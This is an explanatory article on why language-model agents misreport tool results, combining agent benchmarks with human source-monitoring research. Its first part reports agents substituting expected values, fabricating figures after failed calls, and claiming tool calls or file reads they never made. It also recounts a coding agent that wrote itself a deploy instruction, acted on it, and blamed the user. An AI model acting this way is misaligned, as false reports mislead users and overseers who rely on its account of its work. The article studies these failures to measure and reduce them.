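# Why language model agents confuse tool outputs with their own expectations

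## What an agent reads and writes, and how its report can differ from the tool's result

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It can call tools such as databases, search engines and code interpreters, read what they return, and continue until it has an answer. The user usually sees only that answer, which sometimes misstates what the tools returned. The agent may report the value it would have guessed without the tool, or give a specific value when the tool returned nothing usable.

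*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes one such case, from the development of an analytics platform for factories. An agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was asked for trends in non-conformances (roughly, defects) at the bonding station. It queried the data for a station called BOND-1, which does not exist in that factory. The query returned zero rows and no error message, a result that is easy to mistake for an absence of defects without checking the station's name. The agent concluded that there were no failures on record and confidently reported that quality at the bonding station was excellent, although the correct data was available the whole time.

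### The loop and the text inside it

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, a model only writes requests to use tools, and other software carries them out. Researchers call the software around the model the harness. It sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model writes a structured request containing a tool's name and some arguments. The harness reads the request, runs the query or script, and collects the output. It then sends the model a longer history that contains the original messages, the model's request, and the output as text. The model reads all of that and writes either another request or a final answer.

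A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it, and repeats. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a template turns a conversation's list of messages into a single sequence, usually with special control tokens that mark where the user's turn or the model's turn begins. These markers differ between model families. Tool results enter the same sequence. In Anthropic's interface, the software returns them in a message with the user role, so a person's words and a database's output can have the same role, and a label on each block of content distinguishes them.

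The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once, and all the information the agent has about the current run must fit in it. Attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it computes the next one, giving some more weight than others. Copying a figure from a tool result depends on giving weight to the right tokens. The model also has parametric knowledge, which it can recall from its trained weights without reading it in the prompt. Most of this knowledge comes from pre-training on a huge body of text. Pre-training is followed by post-training, such as fine-tuning on conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score. A chat model also learns what the role markers mean during post-training.

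When an agent writes "1,187" in its final answer, the figure may have come from a tool result through attention, from knowledge stored in the model's weights, or from a mixture of the two. The tokens look the same in every case, and nothing in the format ensures that the answer copies the result.

### Five kinds of error

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, use a notation that makes the possible errors easier to separate. Slightly simplified, it reads

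$$y = M(q, s, c, z)$$

where M is the model, q the user's query, s the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), c the call, z the payload that the tool returns, and y the final answer. In a longer run c and z become lists. A payload is valid for a query, written V_q(z) = 1, if it contains usable data for that query, and otherwise V_q(z) = 0. Validity is relative to the question: a perfectly good customer record is an invalid payload if it lacks the one field the user asked about. When a call fails, the failure may be signalled, as with a timeout or a server error, or unsignalled, in which case the status reads "ok" and the content is empty, redacted, garbled or cut short.

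Let e be the model's expectation, the value it would give without the tool, whether recalled from training or worked out from the prompt. Transcripts don't show e, so experimenters either estimate it by asking the model the same question without the tool, or choose questions with a well-known answer and assume the model has learned it.

Suppose a user asks an agent how many pumps a warehouse holds and mentions that there were 1,450 last month. The agent's expectation is then probably 1,450 or close to it.

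| Error | What the tool returns (z) | What the agent writes (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 1,187 | "The stock database shows 1,450 pumps." |
| Fabrication after a failed call | Status "ok", empty value | "The stock database shows 1,450 pumps." |
| Describing a call that never happened | Nothing, because no query ran | "I checked the stock database: 1,450 pumps." |
| Altering a value while copying it | 1,187 | "The stock database shows 1,178 pumps." |
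| Accepting a faulty result | −40 | "The stock database shows −40 pumps." |

Substitution is, by definition, a case where the payload is valid but y contains the model's expectation, e, instead of the value in z. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for it with mock tools whose return values deliberately differ from what a model has probably memorised. In Soni's example for graders, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 while the training data suggests about $180, and the error is to answer with the remembered price. Soni's category, "result-ignore", is wider than substitution because it also includes empty or generic answers from a model that had specific data in front of it. Soni cautions that the benchmark can show that an answer departs from the tool's value, but not that the competing value came from memory. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the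 model, has a section on misrepresented tool results. Researchers were able to examine the network's internals in a case where the two competing numbers were 491 and 492.

Fabrication after a failed call also usually draws on expectation, because a specific value has to come from somewhere. Sethi and colleagues give the example of a request for a bank balance to which the tool responds with status "ok" and the characters "#Zx!!". An agent that answers "$4,182.30" has invented a balance. Their definition of fabrication also covers passing on "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance, and reading missing data as zero or "none". The bonding-station summary belongs in that last group, but it is less clear there that the model expected anything in particular about bonding; it may only have misread an empty table. Sethi and colleagues also track responses that contain no value but still mislead, such as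 "I am not able to access account balances" from an agent whose tool exists to fetch them. Such a response gives a false account of what happened, though it doesn't fit any row of the table. How often agents do these things depends most on whether the failure was signalled.

An agent can describe a tool call it never made. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, traced how this happened in one harness, where models wrote their tool requests as plain text and the harness gave priority to any line that began with "Final Answer". In 469 runs of commercial models no tool call went through, and in 462 of those the model had written the request and the final answer together. The harness took the answer and ended the episode before the tool ran, so the user got the result the model expected. The harness was partly responsible, since Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in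 61% of runs with this setup and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. Soni saw a similar pattern in a smaller model, glm-4-9b, which wrote answers in the style of "Per" followed by a tool's name, with plausible figures, without having called any tool.

Better interfaces have not eliminated the problem, at least for agents' claims about their work in general. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier coding agents to review sets of files and compared the final reports with the transcripts. In two-thirds of runs, the agent did not open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

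An agent may alter a value while copying it for reasons unrelated to its expectations. If it reports 1,187 as 1,178, it most likely made a slip in copying the digits. The cause is less clear when a database returns the surname "Jonson" and the agent writes "Johnson". This is a small copying error, but it also replaces the name with a more familiar spelling, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether expectation caused it.

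Accepting a faulty result differs from the other failures because the agent accurately reports what the tool returned. The database did return −40. The agent's mistake, called silent ingestion, was to accept an impossible number at first sight, without retrying the call or flagging the result. Gurram produced such cases by changing one argument of the agent's first call after the model had written it and before the tool ran, so that a request about London, for example, fetched data for Manchester. The agent could catch the problem only by examining the result critically. The change turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. A strong expectation would have helped here. Telling an agent to trust the tool over its own beliefs should reduce substitution, but it does nothing against silent ingestion and could plausibly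 make it worse.

### What is true, and what the tool returned

It is easy to confuse the question of how many pumps are in the warehouse with the question of what the database returned. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference. It models the agent as acting in an environment whose true state it cannot see, so the agent has to work from observations that each give a partial view. The number of pumps is part of the state, and a tool result is an observation. Anyone with the transcript can look up what the database returned, but finding out how many pumps there are may require a walk through the warehouse.

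An agent may have good reason to doubt a tool, since databases go stale and scripts have bugs. But even if the stock database is broken and 1,450 is the right number of pumps, "The database shows 1,450" would still be false, and the user would lose the one clue that the database is broken. The honest way to express the doubt is to report the value as received and then say what seems wrong with it, never to replace the value. Soni's system prompt for the finance tasks contains this rule for unusual values. The prompt also requires the model to treat tool output as ground truth, which is a much stronger demand, because a model can follow the reporting rule without believing the tool. Since Soni's tools are mock-ups, a model that answers with the remembered price might be closer to the real market, but it would still fail the test, and should, because the test is about reporting.

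The same reasoning applies when a tool returns no value. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, judge a report by the evidence the model saw. If a test runner crashes, the claim "the tests pass" is unsupported, even if every test passes after someone repairs the runner. They distinguish false success from fabricated detail. False success is a claim that an action or check succeeded when nothing in the transcript supports it. Fabricated detail is concrete content that would need evidence the model never received.

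Older definitions of hallucination don't fit tool results well. Lin and colleagues note that hallucinations are usually divided into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. A tool result is not the user's input, and it may not be true. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of the interaction, or to the agent's current observations of its environment. If writing an answer counts as an action, as it does for Lin and colleagues, then substitution is unfaithful to an observation, or to the history if the result came back many steps earlier.

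Zhang and colleagues separate hallucinated actions from actions that are merely wrong, and one of their cases contains both. In a simulated company, an agent had to message two employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to switch to the chat with Mark Johnson, but it formatted the click command incorrectly and the screen did not change. This was an ordinary mistake, made because the agent didn't know the interface. The agent then sent Mark's password to Mike, although its latest observation still showed the chat with Mike. In this second action, which was a hallucination under their definition, the agent relied on what it expected its click to do instead of what the screen showed.

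Measuring any of this requires comparing the answer with the payload. Task-success scores do not make that comparison, and they count both a truthful "the lookup failed" and an invented balance as a missing answer. Many studies therefore use model-graded evaluation, in which a second language model reads the transcript and labels the response. When Zhang and colleagues checked three such graders against human labels on 160 samples, each agreed with the humans about 76% of the time. What the grader sees matters at least as much as its ability. Gurram scored the runs with altered arguments in two ways. A rule-based check against the tools' actual output found that the alteration raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, while a panel of three model graders, which saw only a description of the task, found an increase of 2.5 points. Human annotators given the same descriptions did no better.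 Gurram replayed the tools to settle 18 disagreements between the annotators and the rule-based check, and the replay supported the check in 16 and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result.

### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why a model reports a different value from the correct one in its context window, or reports a value when there was none. It may lose track of where a value came from, much as people sometimes remember an imagined event as one they witnessed. Its own answer may outweigh the tool's when the two disagree. It may fill gaps left by failed calls, especially when the calls returned no error. Or its training may have rewarded reports that look complete, regardless of what happened during the run. A single case is rarely enough to distinguish these explanations. The second fits BOND-1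 poorly because the tool returned an empty table, so there was no competing answer to outweigh, but the transcript is compatible with the other three.

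## How people tell what they perceived from what they imagined

The idea that a model loses track of where a value came from borrows from research on human memory. People fill out their memories with general knowledge. Someone who reads a story infers what probably happened, and may later remember those inferences as part of the story. The psychologist Marcia Johnson, who describes the beginnings of this research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, wondered what stops people who construct so much of what they remember from drifting into fabrication more often. She and Carol Raye called the processes that separate real from imagined events "reality monitoring", and published a theory of them in 1981.

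*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) presented a broader framework that covers judgements about any kind of origin, such as whether gossip came from a friend or a newspaper. The paper applied it to eyewitness testimony, cryptomnesia (taking someone else's idea for one's own) and fiction that people come to remember as fact. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring in which people distinguish what happened in the world from what happened only in their heads.

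### Memories without labels

The framework's central claim is that memories are not labelled with their source, so people have to infer it. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the features people can use: sensory detail such as colour or pitch, context such as time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of "cognitive operations", the mental work of reasoning about something or making it up. A person who remembers how a news story sounded, but no pictures, will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

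The inference usually works because memories of perceived events contain, on average, more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the effort that produced them. But the two kinds of memory overlap. In one experiment that Garrison and colleagues describe, people heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. They were more likely to say later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own.

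On this account people may weigh the features against each other. A simple way to write that down is

$$E = w_s S + w_c C - w_o O$$

where S is the amount of sensory detail, C the amount of contextual detail, O the trace of mental effort, and the w's are the weights a person gives them. The person judges the event real if E is above some cut-off. The framework isn't committed to this formula, and people may instead compare a memory with similar ones from the past. Still, the formula helps to show how an error can arise. A vivid image has a high S, and an image that came to mind effortlessly has a low O. Someone may also give too much weight to vividness, or set the cut-off too low.

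People can also check a memory more deliberately, which is slower and relies on evidence from outside the memory. For example, a train ticket in a coat pocket supports the memory of a journey, and a companion who remembers the day differently casts doubt on it.

Brain imaging hasn't clearly located this process in the brain. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, pooled nine studies with 172 healthy people. They found activity in the cerebellum and in the right anterior medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that earlier work had linked to reality monitoring. However, few regions remained significant after correcting for testing many places in the brain at once.

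### The standard task and its scoring

A reality-monitoring experiment has a study phase, in which participants perceive some items and imagine others, and a test phase, in which they say which was which. Researchers have since adapted the task for language models. Garrison and colleagues tested 45 native English speakers on 288 familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants saw or heard the whole pair in half of the study trials and had to supply the missing second word in the other half. They then said the completed pair either aloud or silently. In the test phase, they were given the first word of each pair, mixed with new words, and had to say whether its partner had been "perceived", "imagined" or "new".

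The answers yield three scores. Recognition, or how well people tell old items from new ones, is the share of old items they call old minus the share of new items they call old. Source accuracy is the share of recognised items that they assign to the right source. Garrison and colleagues' third score is based only on errors. For imagined items, it is the number of "perceived" answers divided by the total number of "perceived" and "new" answers.

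Recognition differs from source accuracy, because a person can recognise an item easily and still be wrong about its origin. Participants recognised imagined words better than perceived ones (89.8% versus 82.8%), probably because producing a word makes it more memorable. Yet they were less accurate about the source of imagined words when they heard the pairs through headphones than when they read them on a screen. This fits the framework well, since inner speech resembles a heard voice more than it resembles printed text. Speaking the pair aloud improved source accuracy, even though participants spoke both the perceived and the imagined words. When experimenters force quick answers, people can tell old items from new before they can tell seen items from imagined ones.

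Using the third score, Garrison and colleagues found an externalisation bias, meaning that people mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. They cite many earlier studies with the same result. But their score may exaggerate the bias, as a made-up set of answers shows.

| Item | Answer "perceived" | Answer "imagined" | Answer "new" | Confusions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
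| 100 perceived words | 73 | 10 | 17 | 10 of 27, or 37% |
| 100 imagined words | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 of 20, or 50% |

Here people confuse the sources ten times in each direction. The score still shows an externalisation bias because people forget more of the perceived words, and forgotten words enlarge the denominator. Participants in the real experiment did recognise fewer perceived words, so forgetting could explain some of the asymmetry.

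A much larger experiment found the opposite. *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (Moseley, Aleman and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,375 people on a source-memory task, at 11 sites and online. Participants were told either to listen to a recording of a word or to imagine hearing it, and then the word appeared on a screen. They later saw all 48 words again among 24 new ones and gave the right answer 65% of the time. On average, they called 6.26 heard words imagined and 4.04 imagined words heard. These are raw counts of confusions, so forgetting can't distort them in the same way.

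The direction of the bias therefore varies with the task, so externalisation is not a fixed law of human memory. One possible reason is that people expect to remember different things in different tasks. Someone who had to come up with "Hardy" may expect to remember the effort and, if they don't, may conclude that the word was given. Garrison and colleagues mention an old name for this pattern, the "it had to be you" effect. In Moseley and colleagues' task, nobody had to come up with a word. The distinctive feature was the voice, so someone who didn't remember a voice would naturally answer "imagined". Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

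### When an image is strong enough to seem real

Memory tests don't show whether the confusion was there from the start or arose later. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) examined the moment of perception. It built on a 1910 experiment in which Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of the participants mistook the pictures for their own imagination.

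Dijkstra and Fleming asked people online to imagine stripes tilted in a given direction while looking at flickering visual noise. After each trial, participants rated how vivid their mental image had been. On the last trial, real stripes slowly faded in until they were barely detectable, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. Participants then said whether they thought they had seen something real or only imagined it. Each person did only one such trial, because people who know real patterns may appear start looking for them.

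The experiment could distinguish between three accounts. If the brain keeps imagery and perception apart, the tilt shouldn't matter. If it discounts whatever matches the person's intention to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should be less likely to judge a matching pattern real. If the two signals add up to one experience, people should judge a matching pattern real more often, and those who do so should report more vivid imagery.

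The results fit the account in which the signals add up. Among the 272 participants, 41% of those shown a matching pattern judged it real, compared with 25% of those shown a perpendicular one. In the matching group, people who judged the pattern real rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12) than people who thought they had imagined it (2.16). Some of them might have rated the real pattern by mistake instead of their own image, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed no pattern. Those who wrongly believed they had seen something real still reported more vivid imagery than those who didn't, 2.80 against 2.29. The difference between matching and perpendicular patterns is stronger evidence than the vividness ratings, because vividness and the judgement of reality are both self-reports, and some people may give higher answers to both.

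Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that people judge an experience real when its strength crosses a threshold. A small model shows what follows from this. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose the strength of imagined items varies around a mean of 1 and that of perceived items around a mean of 2.5, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The person calls everything above 1.75 real. The chance that an imagined item passes is then

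$$P(\text{“real”} \mid \text{imagined}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.75 - 1}{1}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.75) \approx 0.23$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. If imagery becomes more vivid and its mean rises to 1.5, the chance becomes 1 − Φ(0.25), or about 40%. But a lower cut-off has exactly the same effect on imagined items, and only the errors on perceived items show which of the two has changed.

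| Situation | Imagined items called real | Perceived items called imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined mean 1, cut-off 1.75 | 23% | 23% |
| More vivid imagery: imagined mean 1.5, cut-off 1.75 | 40% | 23% |
| Laxer cut-off: imagined mean 1, cut-off 1.25 | 40% | 11% |
| Stricter cut-off: imagined mean 1, cut-off 2.25 | 11% | 40% |

In this model, the direction of the bias depends on how strict the cut-off is. Given the same evidence, people with a lax cut-off accept too many imagined items as real, while people with a strict one reject too many items they actually perceived.

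Moseley and colleagues found signs that people who report more hallucinatory experiences, such as hearing unexplained sounds, use a laxer cut-off. In the laboratory, 594 participants listened to bursts of noise, half of which contained faint speech. On average, they reported speech in 23% of the bursts that had none. Those with more hallucinatory experiences reported speech more often both when it was there and when it wasn't, though the correlations were weak (0.18 and 0.14). Their ability to tell speech from noise was not clearly worse.

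Moseley and colleagues found evidence that the same threshold does not govern memory. How often people heard speech in pure noise had almost no correlation (0.02) with how often they remembered imagined words as heard. Hallucinatory experiences were also unrelated to these memory errors, although several smaller studies had found a link. The threshold model is therefore well supported for judging what one is seeing at the moment, but for memory it is better treated as an analogy.

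### What repeated imagining does

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect called imagination inflation. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, describe the usual procedure, which dates from 1996. Participants rate on an eight-point scale how likely it is that each of 40 events happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, they imagine four of eight events that they had rated as unlikely. The experimenters then pretend to have lost the first ratings and ask for new ones. Confidence rises for the imagined events. Very low ratings tend to rise the second time even without imagining, so researchers must compare these events with ones that participants did not imagine.

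Another drawback of studying childhood events is that experimenters rarely know what happened. Goff and Roediger avoided this in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998) by controlling the original event. Participants heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick" and carried out some of the actions, imagined others, and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined some of these actions and some new ones one, three or five times. In a final test, they said which actions came from the first session and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard them. The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first. This held even for actions that had not come up in the first session.

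The effect can also occur with unusual actions. Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, used a similar design with 210 people and added odd actions such as sitting on dice. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus, performing some actions and imagining others. Two weeks later, some remembered performing actions they had imagined only once.

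One explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that people add sensory detail to the memory each time they imagine an action, and with practice the image probably takes less effort to produce. In the notation above, S goes up and O goes down, so the memory more closely resembles that of a real event. A simpler possibility is that imagining something makes it familiar, so it comes to mind more easily, and people take that ease as a sign that it happened. The review *Imagination and Memory* finds evidence for both mechanisms. They are hard to separate because repetition increases both vividness and familiarity.

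The size of the effect depends a good deal on what counts as a memory. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, distinguish between believing that an event happened, having an experience of remembering it, and being confident that this experience is accurate. Studies of imagined childhood events have mostly measured belief. It increases only slightly, and people still think on average that the event probably did not happen. Researchers get stronger effects when they also supply false evidence, such as a relative's testimony or a doctored photograph. In those studies, an average of 47% of participants have some experience of remembering, but only 15% have what is likely to count as a full memory. Claims that imagination easily creates whole false memories go well beyond this evidence. Goff and Roediger's result is different in kind because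 their participants said they had performed the action, but breaking a toothpick is also much easier to mix up than a childhood accident.

Reminders about where an image came from can protect people to some extent. Dudek and Polczyk describe an experiment with two kinds of cue. In one, people were told to imagine events through their own eyes, which is not how people usually recall distant childhood events. The other was a questionnaire that mentioned the same events in another context, which gave people another reason to find them familiar. Neither cue was enough alone, but people who received both showed no inflation. Dudek and Polczyk's own experiment, with 279 people, tested whether distrust of one's memory makes inflation worse and found no sign that it does.

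### Guessing the source that fits

When people recognise an item but can't remember where it came from, they usually guess the source that seems most plausible. Psychologists have demonstrated this with statements from two speakers, a doctor and a lawyer. Each speaker makes equal numbers of statements typical of a doctor and typical of a lawyer, so the profession is no guide to who said what. When participants can't remember the speaker, they tend to pick the one whose profession fits the statement. The bias is stronger if they learn the professions only at the test, when it is too late to notice that each speaker makes both kinds of statement. Among 48 German-speaking participants, those who thought the speakers had mostly made statements typical of their own professions also guessed in line with the professions more often.

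The simplest model of this has two parts. Let d be the chance that a person remembers the source of a recognised item, and b the chance of guessing "perceived" when memory fails. An imagined item gets the answer "perceived" only if the person has forgotten the source and then guesses wrongly:

$$P(\text{“perceived”} \mid \text{imagined}) = (1 - d)\,b$$

With illustrative values of d = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the chance of taking an imagined item for a perceived one is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. The chance of the reverse error is (1 − d)(1 − b), or only 8%. A person with a much worse memory and a slight leaning toward "imagined", d = 0.2 and b = 0.4, also takes 32% of imagined items for perceived ones, but calls 48% of perceived items imagined. As with the threshold, the error rate for imagined items alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

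People can't remember the source of a word that was never presented, so when they mistake a new word for an old one, they have to guess its source. The split between "perceived" and "imagined" among these guesses gives an estimate of b.

The model can also be applied roughly to the counts from Moseley and colleagues. If there were as many heard words as imagined ones, and people remembered both sources equally well, then b can be estimated as the share of confusions in which people remembered an imagined word as heard. That share is 4.04 out of 10.30, or 39%. On those assumptions, people who had forgotten the source leaned slightly towards answering "imagined".

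Guessing can make memory look better than it is. Suppose people remember who made a statement 60% of the time, whether or not it fits the speaker's profession. The rest of the time they guess, and 80% of those guesses name the profession that fits the statement. They will be right about 92% of the statements that fit their speaker and 68% of those that don't. People will seem to remember expected sources better, even though their memory is equally good for both. For this reason, *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* treats source memory and source guessing as separate quantities, which expectations affect in different ways.

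Expectations may even affect source memory and guessing in opposite ways. Schaper, Kuhlmann and Bayen, in *Metamemory expectancy illusion and schema-consistent guessing in source monitoring*, compared objects that fit their room, such as an oven in a kitchen, with objects that don't, such as toothpaste in a kitchen. Participants remembered the source better for objects that didn't fit, but when they guessed, they still favoured the room where the object would be expected. The study also tested whether people guess this way on purpose, to make up for sources they think they remember badly. That doesn't seem to be the reason, because changing what participants believed about their own memory did not change how they guessed.

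## The view that models lose track of where a value came from

Suppose an agent is preparing an inventory report. Before querying the stock database, it writes in its notes that there are probably about 1,450 pumps. The database returns 1,187. The agent then looks up prices, suppliers and delivery dates, and writes the report twenty steps later. By then both numbers are in the transcript as ordinary tokens. To write "The database shows 1,187", the agent has to find the numbers for pumps and then work out which of them came from the database. If it gets the second part wrong, it substitutes its own estimate for the database's figure.

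Agents make it harder to track where a value came from when they restate what they read. After the query, the agent might note "stock: about 1,200", and later credit the rounded figure to the database. *Tokengeist* (2026) presents a method for tracing a statement in a model's answer back through earlier turns, and its results suggest how hard such chains are to follow. On four open-weight models, methods that searched the whole transcript in a single pass found only 11–38% of the sources. Going back turn by turn, and checking what each intermediate statement relied on, raised this to 82–94%. These figures describe tracing methods, not the agents' own abilities, but an agent that has to name a source faces a similar task.

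The confusion could also arise inside the network, without any written note. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. The database's figure and the model's expectation both contribute to this list. If the network keeps no separate record of where each contribution came from, nothing distinguishes a strong expectation from a value the model has just read. Imagery and perception seemed to add up in a similar way in Dijkstra and Fleming's experiment.

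Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, have reported mix-ups of the first kind. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects several. Dwyer's *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* describes one of them, in which the agent listed five typos in a draft article, wrote itself the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. It then insisted that Dwyer had sent the instruction. Young reported on the forum LessWrong that the same agent, while monitoring training runs on its own, wrote itself messages that began with the word "Human" and then acted on them.

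The model may not have caused the error. Dwyer at first suspected that the harness was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, in which case the model correctly read labels that were wrong. Readers then described similar problems with other interfaces and models, often in conversations that had nearly filled the context window. These reports are also anecdotes, and they all involve instructions rather than tool results.

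### A reality-monitoring test for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a word-pair task much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people. Four were versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The others were Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and a larger Llama 4 model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

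In half the trials, the model received a complete word pair and had to repeat the second word exactly. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It also rated how related the two words were, said whether the second word was "external" (given) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence in that judgement.

Ranjan and colleagues arranged these steps in three ways. The model did all four in a single reply, did them in four successive turns, or worked through all the pairs before judging the sources. The last, delayed arrangement used 10 or 20 pairs, half of each kind, and the model saw only the first word of a pair when it had to say where the second had come from. The pairs and the test were in the same conversation, so in principle the model could look back and check whether the second word had been given or left blank.

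In the two arrangements without a delay, the models recognised their own words every time. Their mistakes were with given words, mostly in trials where they had failed to copy the word. Gemma 3 12B copied least reliably, writing a different word in 63% of trials with a given word when it did everything in one reply. For correctly copied words, Ranjan and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that source judgements were 91% accurate for Gemma 3 12B and at least 95% accurate for the other models with reliable estimates. The 91% is an average, and Gemma 3 12B did much worse when the steps were spread over four turns. It copied much better in that arrangement, but it judged the source correctly for only 53.5% of the 129 words it had copied, compared with all 53 in the single-reply arrangement.

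The copying failures are arguably closer to what goes wrong in agents than the source judgements are, because the model writes a different word from the one in front of it. The scoring is a little unfair to a model that replaces the given word and then answers "internal", since that answer is right about the word it wrote. Going by the published percentages, Gemma 3 12B did this with all 15 of the words it miscopied in the four-turn arrangement. It had not lost track of where those words came from, so something else must have caused the replacements.

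With a delay, the pattern reversed, and models did better on given words than on their own.

| Delayed test, average of six models | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Given words called "external" (correct) | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Own words called "external" (wrong) | 61.5% | 43.3% |

It is tempting to read the first column as good memory for given words and poor memory for self-generated ones. But a model that answers "external" most of the time will score well on given words whatever it can tell about them. One version of Gemma 3 27B went so far as to call all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs without feedback. The guessing model from the research on people separates the two things. Here d is again the chance of knowing the source, and b the chance of guessing "external" otherwise. Without feedback,

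$$d + (1-d)\,b = 0.763 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-d)\,b = 0.615$$

which gives d ≈ 0.15 and b ≈ 0.72. On average, then, the models could tell the source of about one word in seven and otherwise leaned heavily towards "external".

One model, Llama 3.3, probably accounts for most of that small ability. Ranjan and colleagues also computed d′, the distance between the two kinds of item in standard deviations, which was 1.5 in the earlier threshold example with imagined and perceived items. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 for 10 pairs and 1.62 for 20. Copying errors don't explain the other models' poor results, because without feedback those models also misjudged about a fifth of the given words they had copied correctly, and a far larger share of their own words.

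Feedback, a note at the start of each new trial on whether the previous answer was right, did not help much on average. The same calculation for the second column gives d ≈ 0.13 and b ≈ 0.50, so the lean towards "external" disappeared but the ability to tell sources apart stayed about the same. Individual models changed in different ways. Llama 3.3 improved to 2.28 with 10 pairs, but more often than not its confidence ratings were higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Gemma 3 12B began to favour the wrong answer. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying failure by 3.7, and doubling the number of pairs raised them by about half.

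More important for agents, each feedback note the models received while working through the pairs also stated what type of trial the model had just completed. The transcript therefore contained explicit source labels, but overall accuracy was still about 57%.

Truncated transcripts may explain some of the poor results. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the default setting of the software that ran the models. If that default was too short for some conversations, the software would have dropped the earliest pairs, and the model would have had to guess. Llama 3.3's good results suggest that truncation isn't the whole explanation, but an experiment about looking back through a transcript needs to rule it out.

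### Whether a model can recognise its own words

Besides looking back, a model might identify a source from some trace of whether it was inclined to produce a word in the first place, much as traces of mental effort help people recognise what they imagined. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for such traces in Anthropic's Claude models by changing their activations directly. To obtain a pattern for the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations in a different context "injects" the concept without putting the word into the text.

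When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, the model noticed it and named it correctly in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey then injected an unrelated concept while models were reading a sentence, and asked them either for the word they were thinking of or for a copy of the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on the two requests combined. This counts against the idea that a network blends all its information together, since the models could report the concept and the text separately even though both affected the same tokens.

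However, the result was fragile. Removing an instruction to answer immediately made the Opus models considerably worse, and Lindsey treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not that it is general. The experiment is also an easy case because bread is unrelated to the subject of the sentence, whereas 1,450 and 1,187 are conflicting answers to the same question.

The third experiment comes closest to source monitoring. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but inserted a random word as its answer, a technique called prefilling. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say the word. The model usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the activations from before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for choosing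 it. Injecting the concept later, during the question, had no such effect. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations. A model that relied on the role marker would have claimed the word every time, because the marker assigned the word to the model.

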